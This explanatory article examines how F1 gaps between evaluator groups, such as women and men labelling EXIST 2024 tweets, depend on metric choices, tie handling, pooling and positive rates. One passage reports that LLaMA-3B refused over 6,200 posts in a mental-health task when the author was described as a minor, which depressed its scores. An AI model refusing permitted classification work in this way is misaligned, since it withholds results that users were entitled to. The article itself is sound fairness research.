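# F1 gaps between demographic groups as a measure of how evenly a language-model classifier agrees with its evaluators

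## What is being compared when a classifier's F1 differs between groups?

An F1 gap between demographic groups measures how much more closely a classifier agrees with one group than with another. The classifier is usually a language model that judges whether a post is, for example, sexist, toxic or offensive. People label the same posts, and their labels serve as the standard. Women and men, or younger and older people, don't always choose the same labels, so a researcher can score the model against each group's labels and subtract one score from the other. Many researchers interpret a wide gap as unfairness and a narrowing gap as fairer alignment. Whether that interpretation is correct depends first on what went into the two scores.

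EXIST 2024 is a public dataset of tweets that people have labelled for sexism. In one Spanish tweet, the writer describes a quarrel in a cosplay community that began when they stood up for a friend who was being harassed and ended in ridicule on Facebook. All three women who labelled the tweet answered NO, while two of the three men answered YES. A model must give the tweet a single label, so it will disagree with either all three women or two of the three men.

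An evaluator is a person who labels texts (most papers use the word "annotator"). Reference labels are the human answers that a researcher scores the classifier against. A group-majority label is the label that most evaluators in one group gave to a text. For this tweet, the women's group-majority label is NO and the men's is YES.

### From single answers to F1

Over many tweets, each pairing of a model's answer with a reference label falls into one of four cells. With YES as the positive class, a true positive (TP) is a tweet where both are YES, and a true negative (TN) one where both are NO. A false positive (FP) is a tweet that the model flags against a reference label of NO. A false negative (FN) is one that the model passes although the reference label is YES. Here is an invented example with 100 tweets, 20 of which most women called sexist:

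| | Women's majority: YES | Women's majority: NO |
|---|---|---|
| Model: YES | 12 (TP) | 6 (FP) |
| Model: NO | 8 (FN) | 74 (TN) |

Precision is the share of the model's YES answers that match the reference labels, here 12 of 18, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference YES labels that the model finds, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. Either one alone is easy to push up. A model that flags everything has perfect recall, and a model that flags only the single most blatant tweet probably has perfect precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

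$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot precision \cdot recall}{precision + recall} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

In the example, F1 is 24/38, or 0.63. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall.

It is harder to say what 0.63 is a proportion of, and Hand (2020), in *F*, proposed a transformed score to address this. Dividing F1 by (2 − F1) gives TP / (TP + FP + FN). Of all the tweets that the model or the women called sexist, this is the share that both did. In the example, it is 12 of 26, or 0.46. F1 and the transformed score always rank classifiers in the same order, so F1 also measures the overlap between the two sets of YES answers, which is why it can serve as a measure of agreement.

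Accuracy, the share of all answers that match, can be high even when a classifier finds no positives. The model above has an accuracy of 86%, but a program that answers NO to every tweet would reach 80%, with an F1 of zero. The rarer the positives, the higher this program's accuracy. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) finds that F1 enforces a better balance between the minority and the majority class than error rate does.

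F1 ignores true negatives, so the 74 in the bottom corner could be 7 or 7,400 and the score would still be 0.63. *Evaluation* (2020), a critique of the common measures, adds that F1 depends on how common positives are and makes no allowance for agreement by chance. Both criticisms matter in practice. In the 2023 round of EXIST, a contest for sexism classifiers, the best of 67 entries scored an F1 of 0.81, while answering YES to every tweet scored 0.57 (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, *Overview of EXIST 2023*, 2023). An F1 of 0.57 on those tweets is therefore no evidence that a classifier can detect sexism, though the same score might be respectable on data with few positives.

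Macro-F1 is the plain average of the original F1 and a second F1 computed with NO as the class of interest, so it also counts correct NO answers. In the example, F1 for NO is 148/162, or 0.91, and macro-F1 is 0.77. The average gives each class the same weight, however small the class is. In a three-class example from a Stanford course handout, F1 is 0.90 on a huge neutral class and 0.19 on each of two small ones. The classifier's macro-F1 is 0.43, although 81% of its answers are right.

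*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) reports macro-F1 throughout, which is the average of the F1 scores for YES and NO. On its English tweets from EXIST 2024, always answering NO gives 60.7% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100. The contest organisers report F1 for YES alone in the same yes-or-no task, so F1 scores from two papers may be different quantities even on the same tweets. The choice made little difference in *Combining Transformer Based Language Models with Socio-demographic Information for Improving Sexism Detection* (Pedrosa-Marín, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and Plaza, 2023), where the best way of combining models scored 0.81 for YES, 0.83 for NO and 0.82 for the average. The three scores would differ much more if the positive class were rare.

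### Three meanings of "group"

"The classifier's F1 differs between women and men" can mean that the classifier scores higher on texts *about* one group, on texts *by* one group, or when scored against one group's *labels*.

The groups being compared can be the people a text is about, as when a toxicity classifier handles comments that mention Christians better than comments that mention Muslims. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) cites a well-known example from image captioning. In one dataset, 58% of the captions with a person in a kitchen mention women, and models trained on such data described the person as a woman 63% of the time.

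The standard example of a gap between groups of authors is what Shah and colleagues call the "Wall Street Journal effect". Developers long trained grammar-analysis software on articles from that newspaper, most of them written by middle-aged white men, and the software came to work best on writing by men in that group.

In both cases the researcher sorts texts into two groups and scores each group against a single set of reference labels. Shah and colleagues define error disparity similarly. For a true outcome Y and a prediction Ŷ, the error is |Y − Ŷ|, and a disparity exists when the distribution of that error changes with some attribute of the people concerned. A difference in F1 between the groups might come from the model or equally from the texts, since one group may contain harder texts or more positives.

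When the groups are evaluators, the texts can stay the same while the reference labels, Y, change. Suppose the model answers NO to the cosplay tweet. That answer is a true negative against the women's labels but a false negative against the men's. If a researcher scores the same answers on the same tweets against both groups, the F1 gap (the absolute difference between the two scores) must come entirely from tweets on which the groups' majority labels differ. Only this comparison directly measures alignment, which here means agreement between a classifier's labels and those of a stated group of evaluators. A gap between English and Spanish tweets mixes the two kinds of comparison, because the texts change and so do most of the evaluators.

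Confusing authors with evaluators can hide unfair treatment of authors. Shah and colleagues cite work by Maarten Sap and others, who found that evaluators of hate speech make more mistakes on posts by Black people because they fail to consider the authors' background and linguistic norms. A model that copied those mistakes exactly would match the labels perfectly, so its F1 could be equal for Black and white authors even though it treated Black authors worse.

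The word "mistakes" implies that there is a right label and that the evaluators missed it. Many researchers no longer assume that a right label exists when the task is judging sexism.

### Why evaluator disagreement is kept

Dataset builders used to have several people label each text, keep the majority vote and discard the individual answers. For the cosplay tweet, where the vote is four to two for NO, this practice records only NO and loses the fact that most of the men said YES. Tahaei and Bergler (2024), in *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection*, object that it ignores differences in background that may have shaped the answers and excludes the dissenters. Losing careless answers would do little harm, but if one group dissents consistently, the majority vote removes the information needed to compare groups.

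The EXIST organisers thought the second possibility was correct, because their earlier work had convinced them that people's perception of sexism depends strongly on demographic and cultural background. Plaza and colleagues call the assumption that every expression has one clearly identifiable reading "a convenient idealization, but far from reality". From 2023 the organisers used "learning with disagreement", an approach set out by Alexandra Uma and colleagues, which keeps every evaluator's answer and lets systems learn from all of them.

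Pedrosa-Marín and colleagues sort the ways of using the kept answers into four groups: merging them into a single label, discarding texts that provoke too much disagreement, training directly on the spread of answers, or training on the merged label with the spread as extra information. A label that records the spread is called "soft" (the cosplay tweet's is two sixths YES), and one decided by vote is called "hard".

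The organisers also measured how much voting loses. They scored the majority label of every test tweet against the full spread of six answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score for answering YES to everything. The majority labels scored 0.69, so even a system that predicted them perfectly would miss a good deal of what the six people said.

Some people who want to keep disagreement would weigh it unevenly. Tahaei and Bergler report an argument by Amanda Cercas Curry and colleagues that the vote of the group a text affects should count for more, even when that group is outnumbered. *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* makes a related complaint, that existing datasets fail to ensure that affected groups are represented at all. Someone persuaded by Curry and colleagues would want a sexism classifier to agree with women where women and men differ, and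 would not count the resulting F1 gap as a defect. The absolute difference between two F1 scores cannot reflect that view, because it counts a tilt towards either group as equally bad.

### The running example: EXIST 2024

EXIST stands for "sEXism Identification in Social neTworks". The 2024 edition reused the tweets from 2023 and added a set of memes (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2024, *Overview of EXIST 2024*). The organisers collected tweets by searching for expressions that people commonly use to belittle women, along with more neutral ones, and kept at most one tweet per author. Most of the later analyses use the training portion, which has 3,260 English and 3,660 Spanish tweets.

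The evaluators were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. They were to answer YES if a tweet was sexist itself, but also if it described a sexist situation or criticised sexist behaviour. A woman's complaint about a man groping her on the subway is therefore a YES. Of the two men who answered YES to the cosplay tweet, one took it as sexist in itself and the other as a report of sexism. In their prompt, Mohammadi and colleagues ask only whether a tweet "contains sexism", which is a slightly different question from the one the evaluators answered.

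Six evaluators labelled each tweet. The organisers chose them by gender and by three age bands (18–22, 23–45, and 46 or older), giving what the 2024 overview calls "six different strata". The tweet records show one woman and one man from each band. According to a reconstruction by Mohammadi and colleagues, there were 58 separate blocks of six evaluators in English and 65 in Spanish. Each block labelled about 57 tweets, and no tweet was shared between blocks. That makes 348 English evaluators, 174 of each gender, and 390 Spanish ones, with only 13 people in both sets.

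This is close to ideal for comparing women with men, because three women and three men read each tweet, so neither group's vote can tie. Comparing age bands is more awkward, because each band has only two evaluators per tweet and therefore no majority when they disagree.

Under the hard-label rules in EXIST's official scoring, a label stands only if more than three of the six evaluators gave it, so tweets that split three to three drop out. This removes 856 of the 6,920 training tweets, about one in eight. Because three of the evaluators are women and three are men, a tie means that either both genders were unanimous or both split two to one, and the women's majority is always opposed to the men's. A researcher who applies the rule before comparing genders therefore discards much of the evidence of how they differ.

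The pool of evaluators has limits that no scoring rule can correct. The organisers recruited only women and men because, according to Pedrosa-Marín and colleagues, too few people of other genders were available. About three quarters of the evaluators identify as white. In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) used the data to compare language models with women, men and the three age bands. They point out that some countries have only a handful of evaluators and that indigenous communities have none.

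The blocks were balanced by gender and age but not by country, so evaluators from Poland and Italy mostly read different tweets. Tahaei and Bergler found that those from Poland answered YES 39% of the time and those from Italy 51%. This looks like a larger gap than most, but the difference in tweets could explain some of it.

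## How is the gap calculated, and which choices change it?

The gap is a single subtraction:

$$gap = |F1_a - F1_b|$$

$F1_a$ and $F1_b$ are the classifier's F1 scores against the labels of group a and group b. In an invented example, a classifier flags 40 of 100 texts as sexist. Women mark 50 of the texts as sexist, including 35 that the classifier flags. Men mark 35, including 28 that the classifier flags.

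| | Women's labels | Men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 35 | 28 |
| False positives | 5 | 12 |
| False negatives | 15 | 7 |
| True negatives | 45 | 53 |
| Precision | 35/40 = 0.875 | 28/40 = 0.700 |
| Recall | 35/50 = 0.700 | 28/35 = 0.800 |
| F1 | 70/90 = 0.778 | 56/75 = 0.747 |

The gap is 0.031. The classifier's 40 flags are the same in both columns, so the columns differ only because of the labels. Precision is higher against the women's labels and recall is higher against the men's, and these differences largely cancel in F1.

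Anyone who reports the 0.031 has already made several decisions, and most of them could have gone another way.

### Positive-class F1 or macro-F1

The scores above treat YES as the class of interest. If NO is the class of interest instead, F1 is 90/110 for women (0.818) and 106/125 for men (0.848). Macro-F1, the average of the YES and NO scores, is 0.798 for women and 0.797 for men, so the gap almost disappears. Accuracy is 80% against the women's labels and 81% against the men's. The result therefore depends on which standard score the researcher picks: the classifier agrees more with women by F1 on YES, about equally with both by macro-F1, and slightly more with men by accuracy.

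Each of these calculations is correct. The F1 score for YES is more relevant to moderators who act only on flagged posts, while macro-F1 suits someone who also cares whether the classifier correctly clears harmless posts. But gaps in the two scores can't be compared with each other.

Changing the scale of the score also changes the gap. Hand's transformed score, TP / (TP + FP + FN), always ranks two results in the same order as F1, but here it widens the gap from 0.031 to 0.041. The size of the change depends on the F1 scores themselves, so two systems with equal F1 gaps can have quite unequal gaps on Hand's scale. For example, the difference between F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.53 becomes 0.027, while the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 becomes 0.051.

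### Whose labels go into each score

The table has one label per group for each text. In EXIST, three women read every tweet, so a researcher has to reduce their three answers to one label before calculating F1.

The group-majority label treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. The researcher can instead score the classifier against every individual answer. If two of three women call a tweet sexist and the classifier flags it, that adds two true positives and one false positive.

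Suppose that in the 100-text example three men agree on every text, while three women split two to one on 30 of them (12 of the true positives, 3 of the false positives, 6 of the false negatives and 9 of the true negatives). The classifier's F1 is 192/264, or 0.727, against all 300 of the women's answers, compared with 0.778 against their majority labels. The men's score stays at 0.747, so the gap is now about 0.02 in the men's favour. The classifier's answers and both groups' majority labels haven't changed. The women's score fell because the classifier gives one answer per text, which can't match all three women when they disagree.

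Another option is to score label shares, so that a tweet that two of three women call sexist counts as two thirds of a positive and one third of a negative. If every text has the same number of evaluators, this gives the same F1 as scoring individual answers, because it divides every count by the same number. If the number of evaluators varies, scoring individual answers gives more weight to texts that more people labelled, whereas shares weight all texts equally.

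Some datasets also have an official label that can overrule the vote. In EDOS, a collection of 20,000 English posts, each post has labels from three evaluators and a final label from an expert. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train sexism classifiers when evaluators disagree, reports that the expert's label differs from the majority on 946 posts, or 4.7%. Even a few such changes can widen the gap. In the 100-text example, if an expert changed five of the women's 50 YES labels to NO, all on texts that the classifier had missed, the gap would grow from 0.031 to 0.077.

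### What happens to ties

Ties can arise in EXIST's age bands, which have only two evaluators per tweet. Here is an invented age band with 100 texts, of which the classifier again flags 40:

| | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators say YES | 25 | 22 |
| One says YES, one says NO | 20 | 10 |
| Both say NO | 55 | 8 |

If the researcher drops the 20 ties, F1 is 0.80. Counting ties as YES gives 0.75, counting them as NO gives 0.68, and counting each as half a positive gives 0.72. The treatment of ties therefore changes one group's score by up to 0.12, about four times the gap between women and men in the first example. Dropping the ties gives the highest score here because it removes the texts on which the classifier does worst.

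Published work also differs in how it handles ties. EXIST's official scoring drops three-to-three ties, but Wang and colleagues kept the 665 among their 5,536 training posts. As a check, they also trained a model on only those 665 posts. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.724 before training to 0.653 after, which suggests that a YES or NO label forced onto a tied post is close to arbitrary.

Dropping ties separately for each group also leaves the groups with different sets of texts. This happened when Mohammadi and colleagues sorted English evaluators into three groups by how they label, instead of by gender or age. They scored each group only on tweets that at least one of its members had labelled and on which its members had not tied. Of 342 test tweets, this left 228 for one group, 318 for another and 97 for the smallest. In two of the groups, the "majority" was often just one or two people. Only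 47 tweets had an untied label from all three groups. A gap between these groups' scores can therefore reflect differences in the tweets as well as in the labels.

### Pooled counts or an average over evaluators

With individual answers, the researcher can compute one F1 from all the women's combined true positives, false positives and false negatives, or compute an F1 for each woman and take the average. The two results can differ a good deal because people vary so much in how often they say YES. Mohammadi and colleagues found YES rates from 10.5% to 93.0% among the 348 English evaluators in EXIST.

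If two evaluators at those extremes each label 57 tweets, roughly the number that an EXIST evaluator labels, they give 6 and 53 YES answers. Suppose a classifier labels 23 tweets YES in each set, matching 5 of the first evaluator's YES answers and 22 of the second's. The F1 scores are 10/29 (0.34) and 44/76 (0.58), which average 0.46. Pooling the two sets before calculating F1 gives 54/105 (0.51).

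The pooled score is a weighted average of the evaluators' individual scores. Each evaluator's weight is the number of texts they marked YES plus the number the classifier flagged for them (29 and 76 here), so people who see sexism often count for more. The plain average counts everyone equally, so it more directly measures how well the classifier serves a typical woman. However, it gives noisy scores the same weight as the rest, including the first person's, which depends on only six positives.

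### Difference, ratio and sign

Researchers have compared F1 scores between groups in several ways, and the early comparisons were mostly between sets of texts. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 8,908 pairs of a name and an ambiguous pronoun from Wikipedia, half with feminine pronouns and half with masculine ones. A program has to work out whether the pronoun refers to the name. The dataset's measure of bias is the F1 for feminine pronouns divided by the F1 for masculine pronouns, so 1 means equal performance.

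All four existing systems tested did worse on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones, with feminine-to-masculine score ratios from 0.82 to 0.92. Two of the systems had the same ratio, 0.88. One scored 51.3 out of 100 on feminine pronouns and 58.5 on masculine pronouns, a difference of 7.2 points. The other scored 59.9 and 68.4, a difference of 8.5 points. The two systems are equally biased when measured by ratio, but the second is more biased when measured by difference.

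Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and catalogued 22 measures of gaps between demographic groups, including the F1 difference and the F1 ratio. They prefer differences because a ratio is hard to interpret without the original scores. A ratio makes the same difference look larger when both scores are low. For example, a difference of 0.05 gives a ratio of 0.5 if the F1 scores are 0.05 and 0.10, but 0.94 if they are 0.85 and 0.90.

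One advantage of a ratio over an absolute difference is that it shows which group scored higher. The oldest system that Webster and colleagues tested, a rule-based one from 2013, scored 9.9 points lower on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones in their dataset. On OntoNotes, an older collection of texts, it scored 5.5 points higher on feminine pronouns. The ratios, 0.82 and 1.12, show this reversal, whereas the absolute differences, 9.9 and 5.5, could be mistaken for a larger and a smaller bias in the same direction.

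Like the ratio, a signed gap, such as women's F1 minus men's F1, shows which group scores higher, but it avoids the ratio's distortions. Czarnowska and colleagues tested 15 measures that work for more than two groups, found that only two were signed, and recommended using at least one signed measure. In the 100-text example, the signed gap is +0.031. The sign adds only one character, so there is little reason to omit it.

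### More than two groups

With three age bands or six combinations of age and gender, there is no single subtraction to make. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list the summaries that they found in papers and software tools, and add the variance, which they had not found anyone using for this purpose. For K groups with scores $F_1, \ldots, F_K$ and mean $\bar{F}$, two of the summaries in use and the variance are:

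$$\text{largest-minus-smallest gap} = \max_k F_k - \min_k F_k$$

$$\text{mean absolute deviation} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |F_k - \bar{F}|$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (F_k - \bar{F})^2$$

For two groups with a gap of g, the mean absolute deviation is g/2 and the variance is g²/2, so all three summaries rank systems in the same order. With three or more groups, their rankings can differ. The table shows invented F1 scores for three systems, each scored against six groups and averaging 0.75. The lowest value in each of the last three columns is in bold.

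| System | F1 for the six groups | Largest minus smallest | Mean absolute deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.18 | **0.050** | 0.0054 |
| B | 0.68, 0.68, 0.68, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | **0.14** | 0.070 | 0.0059 |
| C | 0.67, 0.67, 0.75, 0.75, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.053 | **0.0051** |

Each system is the most even by one of the summaries. The largest-minus-smallest gap depends on only two of the six groups. The mean absolute deviation counts every group in proportion to its distance from the mean, so it favours system A, where five groups do equally well and one does much worse. Someone worried about a single neglected group would probably want a measure that counts against system A. The variance squares the distances, so one distant group weighs more. Lum and colleagues show, by proof or simulation, that all three summaries also tend to be too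 high when the scores contain sampling noise.

Another summary averages the differences between all pairs of groups, and here the divisor matters. Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction*, tested software that extracts facts, such as who is married to whom, from Wikipedia sentences. They compared F1 on sentences from articles about women and about men. For one type of fact and x groups, their "disparity score" is

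$$\frac{1}{x}\sum_{j<k} |F1_j - F1_k|$$

and they average this over four types of fact. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that the formula divides by the number of groups when it should divide by the number of pairs. With two groups there is only one pair, so the score is half the ordinary gap (0.016 in the 100-text example). With six groups there are 15 pairs, and the score is two and a half times the average difference. A researcher who split the same evaluators into finer groups could see the disparity score rise for that reason alone.

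Gaut and colleagues also recognised that a small gap means little if the system performs badly for everyone. They therefore subtract the disparity score from the overall F1 to get a "performance parity score". This weights F1 and disparity equally, but with two groups the disparity score is half the gap, so a one-point rise in F1 offsets a two-point increase in the gap. Any such combined score fixes a weighting between quality and equality, and reporting the two groups' F1 scores lets readers choose a different one.

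When there are two groups, the standard deviation across groups, like the disparity score, is half the ordinary gap. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022), a fairness test built from four sets of court cases, defines a fair classifier as one that performs similarly for all groups. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a set of fairness tests for language models in realistic uses, includes FairLex's cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where a model must predict which human rights a state violated. For Claude 4, it reports a "group disparity", measured as a standard deviation, of 9.0 between cases against Central and Eastern European states and cases against other states. The average macro-F1 was 58.6 and the worse group's was 49.6, so the better group's must have been about 67.6, and the ordinary gap is 18 points.

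On the same cases, the small model LLaMA-3B had a disparity of only 1.8, but its average macro-F1 was 14.2. HALF's fairness score for this test depends only on disparity, so LLaMA-3B (0.78) scores far higher than Claude 4 (0.28). *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fairness in speech software, warns that a narrow gap does not imply fairness if performance is poor for every group. This is a strong reason to publish every group's score next to any summary.

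### The same post with a different author

HALF also includes an "F1 difference", but it compares descriptions of a post's author rather than groups of evaluators. For two mental-health tasks, Mekky and colleagues first had a language model remove clues about the author from each post. They then presented the post in 18 versions, one for each combination of gender (male or female), background (Western, Arab or Asian) and age (minor, adult or senior). The F1 difference is the largest difference in F1 between any two versions.

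The reference labels are the same in all 18 versions, so a nonzero difference means that the model's answers changed with the description of the author. The gap between women and men as evaluators instead compares the same model answers with women's labels and with men's labels. A classifier that ignored the author's description would therefore have an F1 difference of zero in HALF, but could still agree with women far more than with men.

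Mekky and colleagues base a model's overall fairness score on a different comparison, the average absolute change in F1 from the neutral version of the post. On the task of identifying the cause of a person's distress, adding a single detail about the author lowered GPT-4.1's F1 by between 1.7 points (for adults) and 2.8 points (for seniors), a spread of only 1.1 points. LLaMA-3B's changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 2.2, a spread of 2.8 points. Yet GPT-4.1 got the worst fairness score of all eight models on this task, 0.10 against LLaMA-3B's 0.53, because every detail moved its F1 away from the neutral result by a similar amount.

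Refusals can also produce a large F1 difference. On the other mental-health task, LLaMA-3B's F1 fell by 35 points when the prompt described the author as a minor. Mekky and colleagues attribute most of that drop to the model's refusals, which numbered more than 6,200 on this task. A missing answer counts as a failure in the F1 scores, so a low score can mean that the model misjudged posts by minors or that it refused to judge them.

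## Can F1 differ when a classifier's error rates are the same?

Yes, F1 can differ if one group's reference labels contain a larger share of positives than the other's. Suppose a classifier catches the same share of positives in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of negatives. If it makes any false positives, its F1 will be higher for the group with the larger share of positives.

Let p be the positive rate, t the true-positive rate (another name for recall) and f the false-positive rate (the share of negatives that the classifier flags). Among N texts there are Npt true positives, N(1−p)f false positives and Np(1−t) false negatives. Putting these into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling N gives

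$$F1 = \frac{2pt}{pt + p + (1-p)f}$$

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula. The table shows the formula's results for a classifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1.

| Positive rate | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.765 |

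The F1 gap is 0.115 between a group that marks half its texts as sexist and one that marks a fifth, even though the classifier's error rates are the same for both. In 100 texts, the first group has 40 true positives and 5 false positives. The second has 16 true positives and 8 false positives, because it has more negatives that the classifier can get wrong. This lowers the second group's precision and therefore its F1. Macro-F1 also depends on the positive rate, but its gap is only about 0.02.

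Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, kept the same pair of error rates and lowered the positive rate to 0.001, where F1 is 0.016. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that changing only the positive rate can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) uses the same effect to construct a hard dataset that gets a higher F1 than an easy one.

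A classifier with no skill also has a gap. If it flags everything, t and f are both 1 and the formula reduces to 2p/(1+p), which rises with p. Answering YES to every tweet scored 0.57 in EXIST 2023, which implies that about 40% of the tweets were positive. In the 100-text example from the previous section, women mark 50 texts as sexist and men mark 35. Flagging all 100 would score 0.667 against the women's labels and 0.519 against the men's, a gap of 0.148. Flagging 40 texts at random would score about 0.444 and 0.373, a gap of about 0.071. The classifier in the example also flags 40 texts, but its gap is 0.031 in the women's favour, less than half the gap from random flagging.

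### Shared texts rule out equal error rates

A classifier can have the same error rates but different F1 scores for two groups when the groups have different texts. This can't happen when women and men label the same texts, unless the classifier is useless.

The classifier gives each text one answer, so it flags the same share of texts whichever group's labels a researcher uses. That share is pt + (1−p)f. If t and f were the same for both groups while p differed, the two shares would differ by (t − f) times the difference in p. Since the shares are equal, t must equal f, which means the classifier flags positives no more often than negatives. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, prove this for any classifier that selects equal shares of two groups with different positive rates. They treat equal selection as a fairness goal that a designer might choose, but here it follows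 from both groups labeling the same texts.

So if women and men label the same texts positive at different rates, and the classifier does better than chance, an F1 gap between the two groups always comes with a difference in error rates. In the 100-text example, the classifier flags 70% of the texts women call sexist and 80% of those men call sexist (the true-positive rates). It also flags 10% of the texts women call harmless and 18.5% of those men call harmless (the false-positive rates).

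### Errors that cancel

F1 can also fail in the opposite direction, by showing no gap when the classifier makes quite different kinds of errors on each group. The formula adds false positives and false negatives together, so swapping their counts leaves F1 unchanged. A group with 40 true positives, 20 false positives and 5 false negatives has an F1 of 80/105, or 0.762. A group with 40 true positives, 5 false positives and 20 false negatives has the same F1, even though the classifier flags too much in the first group and too little in the second. Opitz (2024) notes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that macro-F1 has the same limitation, since it averages scores that ignore how each class's errors divide.

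The F1 gap in the 100-text example falls to zero if women agree with 36 of the classifier's flags instead of 35, and men with 30 instead of 28. Women still mark 50 texts, men still mark 35, and the classifier still flags 40.

| | Women's labels | Men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 36 | 30 |
| False positives | 4 | 10 |
| False negatives | 14 | 5 |
| F1 | 72/90 = 0.80 | 60/75 = 0.80 |

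The classifier missed 14 texts that women wanted flagged and flagged 4 that they did not. For men, it missed 5 and flagged 10 that they did not want flagged. It serves both groups equally in the sense that the F1 gap measures, but the gap does not show which kind of error is more common for each group. A moderator who flagged more texts would probably please women and annoy men.

When two groups label the same texts, the F1 score for each group equals 2pt / (p + f), where p is the share of texts the group marks positive, t is the classifier's true-positive rate against that group's labels, and f is the share of texts the classifier flags. Because f is the same for both groups, F1 scores for groups with different positive rates can match only if the group that marks more texts positive has the lower true-positive rate and the higher precision. The classifier then misses a larger share of that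 group's positives, while a larger share of its flags are wrong by the other group's labels.

### Why error rates differ even under one standard

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that comparing error rates instead of F1 leaves a similar problem, because a group's error rates depend on how its risks are distributed as well as on how well the classifier treats it.

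The main example Corbett-Davies and colleagues use is screening for diabetes, which affects about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans. They calculate from national survey data that if doctors screened everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Among people without diabetes, the shares are 79% and 67%, so the false-positive rates differ by 12 points even though the same threshold applies to everyone. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans, but then some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would go untested while some White Americans at low risk were tested needlessly.

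The general problem is called inframarginality. Whether a rule treats people alike depends on what happens at the margin, near the threshold, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the rule that is best for each individual gives the groups unequal false-positive rates. They add that a similar objection applies to requirements of only approximate equality.

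The same thing can happen with text, even when positive rates are equal. Take two invented sets of 100 posts. In the first, 50 posts each have a 90% chance of a YES from the relevant evaluators and 50 have a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. A classifier that has the exact probabilities and flags every post above 50% will, on average, get 45 true positives and 5 errors of each kind in the first set, for an F1 of 0.90. In the second, it will get 30 true positives and 20 errors of each kind, for an F1 of 0.60. Half the posts in each set are positive and the rule is the same, but the evaluators' answers are harder to predict in the second set.

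Error rates can also be equal because the predictions for one group are worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, studied records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Police had rearrested 21% of the Black defendants and 12% of the white defendants for violent offences. Predictions fitted to the data ranked people about equally well in both groups, but the false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then degraded the predictions for Black defendants by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same averaged score. The false-positive rates became equal only when the predictions for Black defendants were barely better than chance.

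The warning against reading a difference in error rates as a measure of how carefully a developer treated each group also applies when the groups are evaluators. The part about welfare mostly doesn't. A doctor can weigh each patient's own interests, but a decision to flag a post affects its author and all its readers, and women and men have to live with the same decision. Sexism also has no equivalent of a blood test that could settle which group's labels are right.

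Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when error rates should match. They should match under "label shift", where positives are more common in one group but positive cases look alike in both groups, and so do negative ones. A model that ignores group membership then has the same error rates for both, as in the table with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1. When the groups share the same texts but the labels differ, Pfohl and colleagues call this "outcome shift", because the relation between input and outcome depends on the group. Even the best possible predictor may then have unequal error rates.

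Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the data to make the groups' inputs comparable before comparing their scores. This could help with gaps between different sets of texts, but not when women and men have read the same tweets, because their inputs are already the same.

### Which measures can be equal at once

Precision, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate are tied together by the positive rate. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, quote the equation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used to show this, here in the notation of this section:

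$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - precision}{precision} \cdot t$$

If two groups have the same t and the same precision but different p, their f must differ, unless the classifier predicts perfectly or finds no positives. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a closely related result for risk scores at about the same time, and people often call the two results together the "impossibility theorem".

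In the 100-text example, suppose a developer equalizes precision at 0.75 for women and men, so that each group agrees with 30 of the 40 flags. The true-positive rate is then 30/50 (0.60) for women and 30/35 (0.86) for men. F1 is 0.67 for women and 0.80 for men, a gap of 0.13 despite equal precision. Garg and colleagues show that in this situation the ratio of the true-positive rates is always the inverse of the ratio of the positive rates.

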